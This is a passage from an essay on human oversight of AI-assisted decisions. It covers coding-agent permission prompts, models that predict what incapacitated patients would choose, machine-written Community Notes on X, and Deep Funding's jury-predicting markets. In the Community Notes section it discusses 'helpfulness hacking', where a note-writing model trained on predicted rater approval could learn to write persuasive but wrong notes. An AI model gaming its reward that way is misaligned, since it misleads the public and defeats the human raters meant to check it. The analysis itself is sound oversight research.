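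These requirements cover what the overseer is able to do. A permission prompt would meet several of them, since the user can refuse any command and end the session, yet the testers who had those powers let 86 per cent of the dangerous commands through. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, a company would have to measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes, as Anthropic did, and giving them a way to refuse would not be enough. *Keeping an Eye on AI* also warns that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, which creates an illusion of control.

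*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses a more detailed test from earlier research, under which an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own attention, and the motivation to do the job well. A permission prompt reliably provides only the power to intervene.

Faas and colleagues also asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee a program that graded student tests. Each had 20 minutes to check 82 graded answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the program's typical weaknesses or to focus on borderline cases.

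Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight of single outputs as they occur from oversight of the whole system over time. Auto mode moves people towards overseeing the whole system. A company's engineers can set the classifier's rules, read what it blocked and examine some of what it allowed, with enough time and a record of what each command did. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

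That advice assumes users can still follow it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee a machine through practice, and that the machine is now getting that practice instead. Auto mode returns control to the user after the classifier blocks three of the agent's actions in a row. The user then has to judge an unusually difficult case, and may not have read a single command for hours.

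## Predicting the choices of patients who cannot speak for themselves

A patient in a coma can't say whether she wants to be kept on a ventilator, but her doctors still have to decide. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide when an important decision about their treatment comes up. A *surrogate*, often a relative, then decides for them.

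If the patient left instructions, ideally in a written *advance directive*, the surrogate should follow them. Otherwise the surrogate should use *substituted judgement*, trying to make the decision the patient would have made. If nobody knows enough about her for that, the surrogate should decide according to her best interests. Many patients leave no instructions, or only vague ones, so surrogates often have to predict what the patient would have decided without being able to ask her. A machine might predict this better, but it isn't obvious that an accurate prediction would have the same authority as a decision she made herself.

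### From population surveys to personal messages

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed using statistics to make these predictions. Researchers would ask many people about their age, religion, education, health and values, and about which treatments they would want in various imagined situations. A hospital could then use the answers of people similar to a patient to estimate what she would want.

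Funer and Hempeler describe three roles that Rid and Wendler considered for the prediction. It could simply inform the discussion between doctors and surrogate. As a "weak default", it would settle the matter unless the surrogate objected. As a "strong default", it would stand unless there were compelling reasons to think it contradicted the patient's values. A surrogate facing a strong default would be in much the same position as the Chinese judges who must justify departing from a predicted sentence.

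Critics objected that a decision about one woman's life should depend on her own values, not on what other people of her age and religion tend to choose. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, therefore proposed a *personalised patient preference predictor*, or P4, which would be a language model further trained on the patient's own emails, posts, medical records and questionnaire answers. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues write in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that they are working on a prototype but have not yet completed and formally tested one.

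### What the accuracy figures measure

The main argument for such tools is that relatives are often wrong. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that surrogates are "rarely" more than 68 per cent accurate, citing a 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler. The figure is better read as an average than a ceiling, since some surrogates must do better and others worse. It comes from imagined scenarios in which people said what they would want and their relatives tried to guess. Surrogates' own values also seem to influence what they recommend for patients with dementia, according to a study described in Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026).

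In 2025 Starke and Jox, who had earlier criticised the P4 proposal, published a Swiss proof of concept with colleagues, based on 1,811 people. It used different machine-learning methods from the P4 proposal and reached an average accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent, as Earp and colleagues report. GPT-4 did about as well in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, where it saw some of a patient's answers to hypothetical treatment questions and predicted others with 70.5 per cent accuracy. It was more accurate when the options differed more obviously, and those are probably the cases where a family needs the least help.

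A higher figure from a very small test would not show that a newer tool is better. Suppose a tool correctly predicted an average of 80 per cent of the choices of 12 patients, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between patients. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its average accuracy would run from about 70 to 90 per cent, so its true accuracy could be close to the Swiss figure. Asking each patient more questions would hardly narrow that range, because the answers would still come from the same 12 people.

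A program may also reach 70 per cent accuracy with very little information about the individual. If 70 per cent of people would refuse treatment, a program that always answers "refuse" is 70 per cent accurate, but it is wrong about every patient who would have wanted to live. Earp and colleagues themselves cite evidence that basic demographic data could predict preferences as well as surrogates do.

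Language models make this harder to notice, because they contain a lot of information about people in general. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and a broad sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories. The model was choosing for itself, yet its choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Anyone testing a P4 should therefore also run the same model without the patient's data. If the general model scored 70 per cent and the personalised one 73, the patient's writing would account for only three percentage points.

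Personal data can help predict a patient's choices. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a small neural network fitted to 20 of a person's choices about kidney allocation predicted that person's other choices with 82 per cent accuracy. But language models given the same examples in their instructions showed little or no systematic improvement.

Earp and colleagues also rely on a 2024 experiment by Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 people and built a simulation of each. The simulations predicted people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves reproduced them two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that a medical version, if it could achieve 85 per cent accuracy, would be much better than most surrogates. But if people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, the simulations predicted only 0.85 × 0.8, or 68 per cent, correctly. This is the same as the surrogates'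 figure, though the questions were different.

### Unnecessary or unhelpful

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that better accuracy would not justify the proposal. If the patient's messages and records contain evidence of what she would want, the family would do better to read that evidence directly. If they don't, the model will still produce an answer based on patterns in the general population, and the family may mistake it for hers.

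Her example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. Suppose Alice had messaged a close friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed and "hooked to a machine". A P4 might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but the message itself would also show that the remark was recent and part of a serious conversation. If Alice had never written anything relevant, the P4 might predict with equal confidence that she wants to live.

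Marchegiani proposes a *patient preference retriever* instead. It would search Alice's messages and present relevant passages word for word, with dates and sources, sorted into those for and against treatment. Her relatives and doctors would then weigh them.

The dilemma is weak because it assumes that people can weigh the evidence as well as a model can. Alice may have left forty remarks about independence, pain, religion and her children, none of which settles the question. Doctors in Einhorn's study of biopsies identified the right features but combined them badly, and a frightened family may do no better. An experiment could show whether a P4 adds anything when the evidence is scattered, by giving one group of relatives the passages and another group the same passages plus a forecast.

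Retrieval also involves more interpretation than it appears to. In Marchegiani's sample output, Alice's registration as an organ donor counts as a sign that she may not have wanted life-sustaining treatment. But many people who want every chance of survival are also happy to donate their organs if they die. Retrieval can also expose private information, as Marchegiani acknowledges. Quoted messages could reveal an affair or a loss of faith that Alice had hidden from the relatives reading them.

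Earp and colleagues were replying to earlier critics and published a month before Marchegiani, but their paper answers part of her argument. They regard a model's tendency to fall back on general patterns as a technical problem, because developers can choose how strongly the personal data change the model. They also imagine a P4 that gives reasons, for example by citing an email in which John wrote that he would never want to live as Jack's father did after a stroke. A family could check that John wrote the email, but not that it produced the forecast, since a language model can find a supporting quotation for an answer it reached in some other way. Even so, a forecast with checkable quotations would be more useful than one without, and it makes the two proposals seem less opposed.

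### The patient's reasons

Several critics object that even a correct prediction doesn't respect a patient's autonomy if it ignores her reasons. Starke and Jox argued in 2024 that a surrogate who respects her has to reason as she would, which people learn to do by sharing a life with her. Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know whether a patient would want treatment in a coma, even if nobody understands why. They add that relatives would predict a patient's choices better than they do if they usually understood her reasons.

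That reply works for situations the patient has already considered, but in a new situation the patient's reasons matter. Suppose a woman has always said she would refuse a ventilator, because her mother spent her last four months on one. She now has pneumonia and would probably need a ventilator for three days. A model that has learned only that she refuses ventilators will predict another refusal, while someone who knows her reason will suspect that she would accept.

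A related dispute concerns what the machine should predict. Earp and colleagues agree with the philosopher Ben Schwan that it should identify the treatment most consistent with the patient's deeper values, even if panic or weakness of will would have led her to choose differently. On this view, if she would have refused an infusion only because she was terrified of needles, the P4 should recommend the infusion. This is sensible in the case of needles, but it means predicting what she would choose on reflection rather than what she would actually choose. Tests that compare predictions with what people say they would choose would then count the infusion as an error. They also can't show whether a recommendation that departs from a patient's likely answer fits her values.

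### Wishes that change

People also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which only 70 per cent of patients' preferences about care at the end of life were stable over time. Some of the changes in the other 30 per cent may be noise, since anyone might answer a difficult hypothetical question differently on a bad day. A model that averages many answers can reduce this noise, as Goldberg's equations did, but averaging also makes a real change of mind harder to detect.

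In another version of Marchegiani's example, Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that considers withdrawing life support a sin. Recently she confided to a friend that she had begun to doubt this, but she still told her family what they expected to hear. A model trained on all her messages would probably reproduce the older view, because it appears far more often. Giving recent messages more weight might not fix this, because her recent messages to her family repeat the old view too.

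Tests that compare predictions with answers given on the same day miss this problem. Suppose a predictor is right about 85 per cent of patients when tested, and 30 per cent of patients later switch between accepting and refusing treatment. If the switches are unrelated to the predictor's errors, the old predictions will match the current wishes of 0.85 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 64 per cent of patients. Advance directives also go out of date, and NBER's *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients* lists this among their limits. Earp and colleagues hope that a P4 could stay more current by learning from a patient's last weeks or months.

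When a model predicts what a patient who cannot speak would choose, only patients who recover can correct it. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* describes a project at Harborview, a Seattle hospital, whose researcher can confirm his models' predictions only if patients survive and say afterwards that the choice was right. In other settings, later feedback can reveal a mistaken prediction. A film site can ask for another rating, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering model after users complained.

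Wrongly predicted consent is much easier to detect than wrongly predicted refusal, because a patient who received treatment she would have refused may live to say so, while one who died because of the model's mistake cannot. Even survivors' reports are not fully reliable, since illness and recovery can change what a person values. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are about to lose capacity and comparing what they say just beforehand with predictions made from older data. This would at least test the predictions close to the time when they matter.

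Errors could also feed back into the data used to train later models. Prince and colleagues warn that predictions of survival can be self-fulfilling, because doctors who withdraw treatment from patients with a poor prognosis raise the recorded death rate. Something similar could happen with preferences if a hospital recorded predicted refusals as actual refusals and trained its next model on those records.

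### Why accuracy doesn't confer authority

Even if all these problems were solved and a hospital could predict any patient's decision with 99 per cent accuracy, it would still have to ask a conscious patient before operating on her. A surgeon who didn't ask because the software had predicted "yes" would wrong her even if the prediction was right, because the operation requires consent she has actually given.

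The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock make a similar point about advance directives, in a passage that Funer and Hempeler quote. They call a directive "performative, not merely evidentiary". A will works the same way. If a man tells everyone for years that his niece should inherit his house but never signs a will, even perfect evidence of his intention can't take the place of one. Marco Annoni, another critic of the P4, likewise argues that a preference found in someone's messages lacks the authority of an act by which she decided the matter.

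This objection applies equally to relatives, since a daughter's guess about her mother's wishes isn't her mother's decision either. The daughter has authority because the law or her mother gave it to her, and she keeps it even though she is wrong about a third of the time. So more accuracy would not by itself justify moving the decision from the daughter to the machine, though this doesn't mean a hospital should ignore a good forecast. *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility* (2026) similarly concludes that the legitimacy of AI agents that represent patients depends less on how well they predict than on keeping clear who ultimately decides.

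*AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using predictors to inform judgements about a patient's best interests. This largely avoids the objection, because a patient's probable preferences are good evidence of what would be good for her, whether or not she ever made a decision. The prediction would then be one consideration among others, such as her prognosis and how much pain she is in.

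### Helping people decide in advance

If authority comes from an act, the obvious remedy is to help more people perform that act. Funer and Hempeler want developers to put at least as much effort into tools that help people think through and record their wishes as into tools that predict them. Earp and colleagues answer that hospitals have promoted advance directives for decades with limited success. They cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead makes people more likely to receive the care they want. That is a serious problem for the alternative to prediction, although better tools might improve the results.

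Prediction could also help people record their wishes. Diaz Milian (2025) proposes a living will prepared with a P4's help, and others have suggested that a P4 could fill in a draft directive for the person to correct and approve. If she examined the draft carefully, her approval would make the forecast her own decision. She might not, judging by the analysts who sided with their coding agent 86 per cent of the time and mostly felt that the result was theirs. She could answer the most important questions before seeing the draft, and then discuss any differences with a doctor.

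In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 15 people train an AI agent to act as their proxy in planning future care. They reported 86.7 per cent agreement with the agent, an encouraging result from a very small group. The Singapore project behind NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* cites this prototype and now describes its P4 as a "co-pilot" that learns from a person's answers to structured scenarios, shows which values led to each suggestion and points out inconsistencies. A person who is still well can dispute the system's suggestions, so its mistakes are much easier to correct than those of a model that hospital staff first consult when the patient can no longer speak.

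### Consent to being predicted

A person might also decide in advance that her treatment should follow a predictor's output. People already appoint friends as surrogates without knowing what those friends will choose, and the appointment is valid even if a friend later guesses wrong. Signing an instruction to follow a particular predictor would likewise be an act of self-determination, and following it would arguably respect her autonomy at least as much as relying on an appointed relative who might forget her wishes.

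Such consent should name the data the model may use, the decisions it covers and the person who can overrule it. It should also specify what happens if the developer replaces the model, because a woman who tested and trusted one version hasn't agreed to whichever model the hospital uses ten years later. Unlike a brother, a model can't take responsibility for the outcome, so someone at the hospital still has to.

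Consent resolves the objection about authority only for patients who have given it. Marchegiani notes that asking people to opt in faces many of the same obstacles as asking them to write a directive. More people might opt in, because ticking a box is easier than imagining various medical emergencies, but the patients Rid, Wendler and Earp designed these tools for are largely people who never completed any paperwork.

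Most people's approval of preference predictors does not justify presuming an incapacitated patient's consent. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, describe a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9 per cent would want a predictor included in the decision if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2 per cent would not. Inferring from this that a particular patient would have agreed means predicting her preference from population data, which is the practice that needed her consent in the first place. Prince and colleagues suggest that a personalised model could sometimes indicate how a patient would view the use of AI predictions. That might reveal an objection worth respecting, but a prediction that she would approve does not count as her permission.

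## Community Notes written by machines and rated by people

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, now uses AI mainly to propose corrections to misleading posts. People then decide which corrections the public sees. This differs from a preference predictor for patients, which estimates the decision itself.

Volunteers on X can attach a short, sourced note to a post, and other volunteers rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows the note to everyone only if enough raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. By December 2024, about 930,000 people had written or rated at least one note, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). Since September 2025, X has also let outside developers run programs that can write notes but not rate them.

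### Approval that viewpoint does not explain

If X simply counted votes, the larger political camp would decide. It uses a *bridging algorithm* instead, which looks for approval from people on different sides. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give its core formula. With "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, the algorithm models user u's rating of note n as

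r_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

- **μ** is how favourably raters rate notes in general.
- **i_u** is how generous this particular rater is.
- **f_u** and **f_n** represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash.
- **i_n** is the approval that none of the other terms explains. This is the note's helpfulness score, and X shows the note if the score is high enough.

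The algorithm estimates every term from the raters' past ratings. Their politics are not an input, but f_u follows the left-right divide quite closely.

Suppose 80 raters have f_u = −1 and 20 have f_u = 1. They are all equally generous, so i_u is 0 for each, and μ is 0.4.

| | Approval in the group of 80 | Approval in the group of 20 | Approval overall | f_n | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 74% | −0.4 | 0.1 |
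| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.3 |

For note A, the formula gives 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.9 in the large group and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.1 in the small group. Note A would win a simple vote, but note B's helpfulness score is three times as high.

The real algorithm also pulls every i_n towards zero, and only a large number of ratings can overcome the pull, so a good note that few people rate stays hidden. If the pull were as strong as ten extra ratings with an i_n of zero, note B would score 0.27 after 100 ratings but only 0.15 after ten.

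A high score shows agreement, not accuracy. A note that repeats a mistake both groups share gets a higher i_n, and a true correction that one group rejects scores like note A. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), the researcher Renée DiResta describes false claims that officials had rigged the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement all disputed the claims, and both people and machines submitted notes, but none passed.

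### Letting machines write

Li and colleagues, three of whom worked on Community Notes at X, proposed in 2025 that both language models and people write notes, but that only people rate them. They argued that the public trusts notes because of who rates them, and that who drafts them matters much less. Models could find sources and write faster than volunteers, but volunteers would still be better at breaking news and niche subjects.

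They also proposed a training method, *reinforcement learning from community feedback*. It starts with a model that predicts verdicts, like the reward models that stand in for human raters, but this one predicts how several kinds of rater would respond to a draft. The developer combines the predicted ratings into an expected i_n and uses it as the reward for the draft. In the example above, a draft with predicted approval of 90 per cent from one group and 10 per cent from the other would receive a reward of 0.1, and one with 70 per cent from both would receive 0.3. Training would therefore favour notes that both groups are likely to accept.

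The verdict predictor influences every note that the trained note-writing model shows raters, although it has no vote on them. Raters can reject these notes, but they have no chance to approve the kinds of notes that the model has learned not to write.

Li and colleagues worried that such a machine would settle on a bland, inoffensive style, and suggested also rewarding it for originality. A more serious risk, which they call "helpfulness hacking", is that the machine might learn to write notes that are persuasive and seem neutral but are wrong. This would be a form of the over-optimisation seen with other reward models.

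### What raters thought of the notes

Early results favoured machine-written notes. According to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis of X's public data by the think tank R Street, 24 automated accounts wrote 31,464 notes between September 2025 and March 2026. Raters found 18.0 per cent of them helpful, compared with 8.9 per cent of human-written notes. X collected about 304 ratings for each machine-written note it showed and 908 for each human-written one.

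But the machines and people wrote about different posts, because machines had to choose from posts that users had flagged, while people could write about anything. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compared machine and human notes on the same posts. Over three months, Li and Bakker's program wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. They used 108,169 ratings to compare these with 1,332 human notes.

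The raw result was the reverse of R Street's, with 13.1 per cent of the machine's notes rated helpful, compared with 18.0 per cent of the human ones. Timing probably explains much of the gap. The machine had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so on posts with both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes came first. Machine notes also received fewer ratings, with a median of 22 compared with 51 for human notes, which lowered their scores.

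Li and Bakker therefore analysed individual ratings as well. On a scale from 0 to 100, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the machine's notes nearly 10 points higher than human notes. Right-leaning raters scored them only about 1 point higher, which matters in a system that needs approval from both sides. When the same person rated a machine note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71 per cent of the time. The machine's note was rated higher in 54 per cent of the remaining comparisons. These results suggest that raters slightly prefer machine-written notes, and that the two-to-one advantage R Street reported comes largely from which posts the machines wrote about.

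The machine's clearest weakness was deciding when to write a note. When people rated its notes unfavourably, they marked 37 per cent as "not needed", compared with 26 per cent for human notes. It often corrected jokes, satire and personal opinions. Deciding whether a false claim deserves a correction takes judgement, beyond the prediction needed to identify the claim as false.

### From 7 per cent of notes to half

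R Street found that machines wrote 7.4 per cent of all proposed notes. In May 2026 the news site Indicator reported that eight automated accounts were writing half of the notes that X showed to the public. Both figures are right, because they cover different sets of notes and machine writing grew very quickly between the two periods.

| Period | Writers counted | Share of proposed notes | Share of notes shown |
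|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to March 2026 | All machine writers | 7.4% | 13.9% |
| March 2026 | All machine writers | 12.7% | – |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | Eight automated accounts | – | 50.3% |
| June 2026 | X's own writer | 41% | 52% |
| September 2026 | X's own writer | – | 55% |

The June figures come from *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), and the September figure comes from *Briefing* (DiResta, 2026). X itself was producing most of the machine-written notes, through six accounts, although R Street and Indicator had both thought that hobbyists and other small operators ran the busiest accounts.

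X created Community Notes partly so that the company would no longer decide what counts as misinformation. DiResta and her co-authors argue that X has taken back much of that power. According to Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, X's AI note writer uses the same public interface as its competitors and faces the same limits and raters. But X can draft tens of thousands of notes with its own models, while outsiders have to pay for access to the same models and data.

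### The predictions inside X's writer

X's program, the Community Writer, predicts the raters' verdict at several stages:

1. One model predicts whether a post will get a note that raters find helpful. In the largest feed of flagged posts, it lets through only 17 per cent.
2. Two language models draft notes. X has trained one of them on what raters found helpful in the past.
3. More models predict whether raters would approve each draft, and reject most of them.
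4. After a note goes to raters, another model checks the incoming ratings every minute and deletes the note if it seems likely to fail.

In four weeks of June 2026, the program drafted about 240,000 notes. The filters removed five in six before any rater saw them. The program submitted the remaining 40,000 or so, and raters found about 3,600 of those helpful.

Human-written notes reveal some of what the filters miss. Of the posts on which a human-written note had succeeded, 73.4 per cent appeared in the largest feed, but only 55.8 per cent got past the first model. The model had therefore discarded about a quarter of the posts in that feed for which raters approved a human correction. Some of these posts got another chance in a smaller feed after more users flagged them. If people stopped writing notes, such mistakes would be much harder to detect.

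The deletions go further than filtering, because they can replace people's verdict after they have started rating. A note generally needs at least ten ratings before X shows it, but the program can delete a note after three ratings if its prediction is confident enough. This saves raters' time for better notes. To measure how often the program deletes notes that would have succeeded, X could leave a random sample of these notes in place and count how many succeed.

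One filter may also create a feedback loop. It compares each new draft with 100 recent notes that failed, including those the program itself deleted. If the program wrongly deletes a note, it may then reject similar drafts, and no rater would get the chance to correct the mistake.

### What raters stop and what they miss

Raters do stop some bad notes. *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) describes two machine-written notes that raters did not approve. One, about an incident in September 2025, said Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021. The other called the sitting president a "private citizen".

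Raters decide which notes X displays under a post, but a proposed note can do harm before they decide. In October 2025, a machine proposed a note wrongly saying that a recent news video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but people who could see the draft shared screenshots, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post that he later deleted.

Raters find it harder to catch a note that reads well but misuses its sources. In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 to check the sources of 634 health notes that raters had found helpful. About a quarter of the notes failed, because the source was irrelevant or the note misrepresented it. One note answered a false claim about vaccines and heart disease by citing a page that didn't mention the vaccines. People had written all these notes, so the weakness is in the rating and not only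 in machine writing.

A model did most of this checking and may have made mistakes. A note can also fail the check and still be true. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues in which 97 per cent of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Raters may be good at recognising false statements but may not open the links to see whether they support the true ones.

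A machine trained for approval could exploit that habit. The evidence on sources is mildly reassuring so far. Li and Bakker's program cited more credible sites, on average, than human notes did, although a reputable site can still fail to support the claim. But Li and Bakker used general-purpose models, whereas X has trained one of its models on raters' verdicts. Miller and colleagues judge that model's success by those same verdicts, so their results can't show whether it has learned to be persuasive at the expense of accuracy. Finding out would require checking a random sample of the notes X shows against their sources.

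### Too few ratings

The raters' power also depends on how many notes they rate. According to DiResta, 88 per cent of all notes remain undecided, waiting for more ratings. The share has been fairly stable for three years, so machines did not cause the shortage of ratings. Some undecided notes have plenty of ratings but no agreement between the two sides. But in June 2026, 54 per cent had fewer than ten ratings, so they had almost no chance of appearing.

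A note on X stays hidden if raters neglect it, whereas an inattentive user of a coding agent lets a dangerous command through at the permission prompt. Keeping a note hidden is safer when it is wrong, but many accurate corrections never appear. R Street estimates that X would have shown another 6,193 machine-written notes if raters had finished rating 7,040 neglected ones. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the neglected notes are as good as the ones raters reached a verdict on, and raters may have skipped some because they seemed pointless.

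When ratings are scarce, whoever directs the raters' attention has real authority over what the public sees. X notifies raters first about notes by "top writers", a status that depends on having had earlier notes approved. Writers who have succeeded before therefore get more ratings, which give them more chances to have new notes approved.

Asking raters to do more than vote hasn't solved the problem. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which its Grok model drafts a note and revises it in response to raters' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that the revisions improved the notes, but only 1.8 per cent of collaborative notes were rated helpful enough to show, compared with 14.1 per cent of ordinary machine notes and 9.0 per cent of human ones.

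The median collaborative note had five raters, compared with 12 for machine notes and 23 for human ones. Only 41 per cent of those who rated a first version came back for the second. The raters were also more experienced and more politically polarised than usual. Some used their suggestions to object to any use of AI in Community Notes, and Grok rarely acted on those. Three quarters of the posts had no other kind of note, so they may have been harder to correct or less visible.

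### Whether people keep writing

Li and colleagues feared that volunteers would lose interest once machines wrote most of the notes. Up to March 2026, this hadn't happened. People were still writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month, according to R Street.

Later figures are less encouraging. Miller and colleagues report that X was showing 86 per cent more new notes a day in September 2026 than just before it admitted machine writers, and they describe the machines' work as additional to that of people. But for every 100 notes shown before, that makes 186 in September, and if X's six accounts wrote 55 per cent of them, all other writers produced about 84. Some of those 84 came from other machines, so the number of human notes shown seems to have fallen by at least 16 per cent. This is a rough estimate, because the two figures cover slightly different weeks and the amount of news worth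 correcting varies.

If volunteers write fewer notes, the reason may be that they see a good note already there, not that they are discouraged. On posts that both X's program and another writer cover, the program's note comes first 60 per cent of the time. Writing fewer duplicate notes may be a sensible use of people's time. But in June, 30 per cent of the posts with a helpful note had no machine proposal, so losing human writers would still leave many posts uncorrected.

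### Machines as raters

X lets only people rate notes, and as of September 2026 a note could reach the public only through those ratings, whether a person or a machine wrote it. But machines screen notes before people see them, both inside X's own note-writing program and elsewhere. Before an outside program can submit notes, it must pass a test in which one of X's models predicts whether raters would find its notes helpful. For Collaborative Notes, software rejects drafts that a language model classifies as inaccurate.

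R Street proposes going further by adding AI raters trained on the past ratings of people with different political views. Their votes would count for less than human votes, and X would label them and review their quality. AI raters would help with the shortage of raters and could also open every link, which people seem not to do.

Li and colleagues suggest using AI to help human raters instead. For example, two models could argue for and against a note and leave the decision to the rater. Li and colleagues also suggest reusing approved notes on similar posts. This would apply each human verdict to more posts, but a machine would have to predict whether people would accept the old note on the new post.

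The AI raters that R Street describes would be very similar to the model that Li and colleagues want to use to train AI writers, since both predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a note. If X used one model for both jobs, a writer trained to exploit that model's mistakes would find the same mistakes in the rater. Even separate models could share weaknesses if they learned from the same ratings. Human raters would need enough votes to overrule the AI raters, and would have to see some notes before the AI raters had sorted them.

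## Deep Funding and the checking of predictions by sample

X publishes a note only after enough human raters have approved it. Deep Funding, a scheme for paying the developers of free software, requires much less human judgement. Jurors judge a sample of projects, and whoever best predicts their verdicts determines how much money every project gets. This resembles Christiano's counterfactual loop, with a panel of software experts as the overseer.

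### What the scheme funds

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, came up with Deep Funding. Ethereum depends on thousands of pieces of free software, which depend on thousands more, so no committee could assess them all. Gitcoin, an organisation that runs grant rounds for such software, reports in its overview *Deep Funding (AI-PGF)* (2026) that Buterin put up $250,000 for the first contest, with $170,000 for the projects and the rest for people who submitted predictive models.

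A juror sees two projects at a time, says which is more valuable to Ethereum, and estimates how many times more valuable. A formula then finds the shares of the money that best fit all the comparisons. Each model proposes a share for every project, and the organisers pick the model whose shares come closest to the jury's judgements.

A trial in late 2025 covered 45 projects. The organisers' report, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, says that 30 models competed and that the winner's predictions determined the payments. A larger round followed, with $350,000 for 98 projects. The trial's winning model selected 80 of 201 new candidates for this round, and the organisers then removed some by hand.

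A project that receives money passes some of it on to the software it was built from. Suppose go-ethereum, a program for running Ethereum, gets a tenth of the money, or $35,000. If its *originality* score is 80 per cent, it keeps $28,000 and the other $7,000 goes to its dependencies.

### Betting on what a jury would say

In the larger round, prices in a prediction market set each project's share. *Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, describes a market where traders buy and sell tokens that pay out according to the jury's eventual verdicts. A trader who thinks the jury would value a project more highly than the market does can buy its tokens, which raises their price and the project's share. If developers buy their own project's tokens to get a bigger grant, other traders can profit by betting against them.

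The jury won't judge everything, so some tokens pay only if it judges their project. Suppose it will score the originality of four out of 40 projects, and nobody knows which four. A trader pays $1 for 40 tokens, one for each project. The four tokens for the scored projects will pay 25 cents each and the rest nothing, so she is certain to get her dollar back.

She can now swap a project's token for "up" tokens, which each pay 25 cents multiplied by the project's originality score. If an up token costs 0.6 of an ordinary one, she gets 1.67 of them. They pay 33 cents in total if the jury's score is 80 per cent and 21 cents if it is 50 per cent. If the jury never scores the project, the swap costs her nothing, because the token she gave up would have been worthless too. So it makes sense for her to bet on how the jury would score any project, even one it will probably never look at.

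This reasoning requires the jury to choose its cases at random, as Yeung and colleagues acknowledge. But they also propose sending jurors to projects whose prices are volatile, or where somebody has paid for a review. Gitcoin's rules for the round let an evaluator's judgement override the market when volatility is high or manipulation is suspected. That is a sensible use of scarce jurors, but it can miss errors in prices that nobody disputes, just as a machine that consults its overseer only when it is unsure can leave its confident errors unchecked. The organisers would need a separate random sample to check the undisputed prices.

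Traders are also paid for predicting the jurors' mistakes. Yeung and colleagues suggest keeping the jurors' identities secret, so that traders can't anticipate their biases and must instead bet on a project's true value. Secrecy hides an individual juror's quirks, but traders can still learn from earlier verdicts what most jurors favor. One entrant in a later contest found that the jury gave high weights to specifications and to programs for running Ethereum, though few other projects are built on either. The jury's weights had almost no relationship to a standard measure of how much other software depends on a project.

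The market also needs traders. In the trial, traders staked more than $10,000, and of ten subsidised model builders, five made a profit and three a small loss. When the organisers reported on the larger round, it had attracted only $1,500 in trades. The opening prices came from the trial's winning model, and with so little trading the allocation would mostly have been that model's.

People outside the jury also have authority over the result. A committee of three decides which jurors' comparisons count, based on how well the jurors explain them. If the committee members can see the market prices, they may find an explanation more convincing when it agrees with the market, so it would be safer to hide the prices from them. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* recommends adding a predictive contest to every public funding round, partly so that the organisers have another allocation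 to use if fake accounts distort a vote. Someone would then have to decide when a vote is distorted enough to set aside.

### What the jurors were like

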